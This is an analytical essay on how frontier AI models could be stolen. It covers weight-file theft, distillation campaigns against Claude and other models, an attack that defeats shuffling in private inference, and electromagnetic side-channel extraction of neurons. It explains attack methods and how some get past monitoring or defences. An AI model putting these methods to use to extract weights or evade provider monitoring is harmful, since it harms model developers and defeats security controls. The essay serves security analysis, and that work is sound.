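Papers on extraction often ignore rate limits and monitoring. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, excludes both from its setting. Commercial providers, however, watch for unusual traffic. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million queries, or roughly 670 per account. Kim and Kim's attack on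 a single attention layer of width 4,096 would need about 2.1 billion queries, even with direct access to the layer. At 670 queries per account, that would take over three million accounts.

Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities. An attack that sent thousands of slight variations of one prompt might be even easier to spot. But monitoring doesn't stop everything, since MiniMax, one of the three companies, sent over 13 million of those queries.

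Even a perfect attack couldn't have recovered all the weights of a very large model from the text of those 16 million answers. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long and the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, the answers could carry at most 2.7 × 10¹¹ bits, less than 2% of the size of a trillion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. Recovering the weights at 4-bit precision would still take about 15 times as much text.

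### Copying the weight file

RAND lists 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights. Extraction and distillation are two of them. The others include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, compromising a supplier, bribing an employee and getting an accomplice hired. The 32 experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Most also agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible AI-specific methods were.

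A thief who copies the weight file can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. RAND estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

The cost of a break-in is harder to estimate. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and uses $500,000 as an example of what a serious flaw in the Chrome browser might cost. A government that already has such tools would pay much less for each additional attack.

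The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, so a defender can look for unusually large transfers. But a two-terabyte file takes only about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though this will probably become less common.

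RAND counts at least one and arguably two permanent leaks of a leading model's weights, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had shared the weights with some outsiders, so nobody had to extract them.

RAND also recommends interfaces that let employees use a model without freely reading its weights. If such an interface showed the inputs and outputs of each layer, an insider could try to solve for the weights from them. But the outputs needed to determine a linear layer contain at least as many numbers as its weight matrix. A strict limit on how much data leaves the system would therefore hinder extraction as well as ordinary copying.

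Attackers could also steal a developer's algorithmic insights and, with enough computing power, use them to train a competing model. A later RAND report lists 44 ways to steal these insights, which are harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely.

### Copying the behaviour instead

A competitor may not need the weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using Claude's answers to train their own models. The campaigns targeted Claude's strongest abilities, including reasoning, coding and tool use.

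DeepSeek's campaign involved over 150,000 queries, Moonshot's over 3.4 million and MiniMax's over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A thief extracting weights would have had to start again or settle for the old model, but a distiller could keep the answers already collected and add better ones from the new model.

A small number of answers can be useful if the competitor already has a capable model. According to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. The training only had to adjust a model that already had 72 billion weights.

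The NSA, CISA and FBI make broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and alleges that they have collected billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It says that DeepSeek used such data to train its V3 and R1 models, and that distillation greatly reduces the time and money needed to develop a frontier model. China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said the whole industry uses distillation, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

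Outsiders can't easily check these accounts because most of the evidence comes from the companies making the accusations. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The newer allegations about GPT-6 Astra rely largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm them.

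IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks.

The queries can be cheap compared with training a frontier model. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $240,000. The distiller must also pay for a base model and further training, and the resulting model may lack abilities that the collected answers didn't cover.

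| Route | What it yields | What it takes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | exact weights | an intrusion or someone with access | at least one leading model has leaked |
| Distillation | a different model with some of the same abilities | queries, a base model and training | several companies and US agencies report large campaigns |
| Extracting the output layer | one matrix, up to an unknown transformation | $12 or less for two older models, and up to an estimated $8,000 for a GPT-3.5 model | successful in 2024, before providers restricted the method |
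| Extracting all layers | a functionally equivalent model | unknown | no demonstration through a language-model API |

For anyone trying to obtain a frontier model today, full extraction is the least promising of these routes.

### Where attackers have better access

Some small classifiers accept numbers and return numbers. For example, a service might take measurements from a machine and return the probability that the machine will fail. If the service uses a ReLU network with one or two hidden layers, its customers have much of the access that the successful attacks require. Limited precision could still prevent an attack, because many of these services compute in 32 bits or round their answers.

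Distilling a small classifier may also be easier than extracting it. A precise copy is most useful to someone who wants to attack the original, such as by finding inputs that fool it or learning whether a particular person's data was used to train it.

Split inference can expose larger networks. In this arrangement, a customer's device runs the first layers and sends the resulting vector to a server, which runs the rest. A dishonest customer can send a different vector and so choose real-valued inputs to a middle layer. They still see only the final output unless the server returns intermediate results to the device. If the computation moves back and forth between device and server, the customer may get block-level access.

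### Private inference that reveals activations

Private inference lets a customer use a model without revealing their input to the server or seeing the model's weights. The two sides compute on numbers that are encrypted or split into random-looking shares, each of which reveals nothing on its own. Nonlinear steps such as GELU, softmax and layer normalization account for 75% to 90% of the delay, so some systems let the customer's computer perform them on unprotected values.

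*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach, known as linear-only encryption. It can make private inference tens of times faster, but it lets the customer see the values entering and leaving each linear layer. With enough of these values, the customer could solve linear equations to find the weights.

To prevent this, designers shuffle each vector's entries into a new random order for every query. A vector with 100 entries has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, so the customer can't guess the right one.

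Li and colleagues found that the customer doesn't need to know the original order of the neurons, because reordering them consistently doesn't change what the network computes. If two queries produce nearly equal values, the customer can match each entry in one vector with the closest entry in the other. For example, if the first vector is (0.31, −1.20, 0.84) and the second is (0.8402, 0.3099, −1.2001), moving the second vector's first entry to the end lines them up.

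Vectors this close together are normally hard to produce with text. Li and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly and relied on the software's rounding, which adds a small random error each time. At the usual precision, the error is 2⁻¹⁸, or about 0.000004. This randomness would disrupt an attack that measures small differences in the output, but here it produces the slightly different vectors the attacker needs.

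Li and colleagues matched over 99% of the entries at that precision in the layers they checked. Each query reveals vectors from every layer, so the number of queries depends on the width of the widest layer, not the number of layers. The attack took 32,768 queries for Pythia-70M and about 49,000 for GPT-2, both small language models. They estimated that each attack would cost under a dollar at ordinary API prices.

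The table gives each model's perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Extracted copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Extracted copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The fine-tuning took at most six minutes. It can explain why the final figures are so close to the originals, but not why the extracted copies worked before fine-tuning. A model that guessed tokens uniformly at random would have a perplexity of around 50,000.

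This attack recovered weights throughout complete transformers, which nobody has done through an ordinary API. It can reach the middle blocks because the private-inference system gives the customer those blocks' inputs and outputs. Larger models may still be harder to copy. Li and colleagues say that accuracy tends to fall as models grow, and that layers with more inputs are harder to extract. Nearly identical vectors also produce equations that magnify small errors, so the researchers used 16 times as many queries as the theoretical minimum.

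### Reading neurons from a chip's emissions

An attacker with physical access to a device can measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs a neural network. Security researchers call these unintended signals side channels. In *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2024) used electromagnetic emissions to tell when a neuron was active.

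The target was a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. To apply ReLU, it combined each neuron's sum with a mask of 32 ones if the sum was positive or 32 zeros if it was negative. This takes the same time in both cases, which protects against timing attacks, but processing the ones produces different emissions from processing the zeros. A clustering program sorted recordings of these emissions into two groups that matched the neurons' states, with an average success rate of 100% across 12 neurons.

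The attacker can then find a chosen neuron's critical points by the usual binary search, reading the neuron's state from the emissions instead of looking for a bend in the network's output. With enough of these points, the attacker can determine the neuron's signature.

The emissions also show which neuron switched, so the attacker doesn't confuse neurons from different layers. They make the signs easier to find too, because neurons in the same layer run the same code and their active states give similar recordings. The attacker only has to decide once per layer which group of recordings is the active one, by checking which choice makes the next layer's equations fit.

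The side channel effectively divides the network at every activation function. Average pooling and batch normalization are linear, so the attacker can include them in the equations between consecutive ReLUs.

Coqueret and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels. They used a shortened version of MobileNetV1, a convolutional network designed for small devices.

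| Target | Parameters | Queries | Test images given the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetV1 | 5,234 | 456,000 | 88.4% |

A model trained to imitate the MobileNet using the attack's own queries agreed with the MobileNet on only 21.1% of test images. Those queries were random inputs, however, and an imitation trained on real photographs might have done much better.

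Errors still built up with depth. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest weight error in the MobileNet rose from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the eleventh. The last layer has no ReLU for the side channel to reveal, so the researchers trained a replacement layer, and that replacement caused most of the disagreement. With the true last layer, agreement rose to 99.56%.

These extractions assume that one recording always reveals a neuron's state correctly. An attacker who needs ten recordings must make ten times as many queries. At an assumed 20 milliseconds per query, the attack on the larger network would take over two weeks with one recording and about five months with ten. On a device that doesn't protect its memory, reading the weights directly would be much simpler.

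The method also depends on ReLU's two distinct states, which GELU and SiLU don't have. A cloud customer has no physical access to the service's processors. Someone inside a data centre might, but the experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are.

### How seriously do experts take the threat?

In *Model Extraction from Neural Networks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2024) called the attack by Canales-Martínez and colleagues "much more theoretical than practical". He didn't explain why, but the experiment supports him. The target model had 1.2 million parameters, and the attack recovered only the signs of its neurons.

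Schneier was commenting on one paper, and his description fits some later work less well. The attack by Li and colleagues produced working copies of two language models at very little cost, but only from a system that exposed the models' internal values. His description still fits attempts to extract every layer of a frontier model through its API.

Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University see a more urgent danger. In the university's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, Aysu says that extraction attacks "are already happening" and becoming more frequent. He adds that many commercial AI systems, including ChatGPT, are neural networks.

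ChatGPT uses a neural network, but we can infer little from that about how easily someone could extract it. Kurian and Aysu extracted the parameters of the networks they tested in 14 minutes to four hours, under conditions that ChatGPT's customers don't have. The announcement also includes no example of a criminal or a competitor using such an attack. If Aysu was referring to published research, he was right that the attacks were becoming more common.

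Kurian and Aysu proposed a defence that trains neurons in the same layer to have similar weights. They expected similar neurons to switch together, which would mix their signals. This changed accuracy by less than 1%, and attacks lasting days failed to extract the protected networks.

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported breaking this defence. Similar neurons rarely switched together when the attacker's steps were small. The old attack had failed because it wrongly grouped measurements from different neurons. With 784 inputs, it treated two signatures as the same if as few as ten of their scaled weights agreed. Wu and colleagues compared all the available weights and the bias, which raised the share of first-layer signatures recovered from 0% to 100% in six small MNIST networks. They didn't report extracting the remaining layers.

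An owner therefore can't assume that a network, even a frontier model, is safe just because existing attacks fail on it. But Wu and colleagues succeeded because the attacker already had the necessary measurements and only needed to sort them better. Nobody has shown how to obtain equivalent measurements from the middle layers of a language model through its API.

Researchers who develop extraction attacks often present their results as progress towards larger targets. Wu and colleagues call extraction a fundamental threat and argue that recent advances expose a wider range of models and interfaces. That range has grown since 2020, with new attacks on convolutional networks, smooth activations and parts of transformers. However, the transformer results came mostly from giving attackers more access. They are a warning to anyone who builds a system that offers such access, but much weaker evidence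 that customers who can send only text are getting closer to a frontier model's weights.
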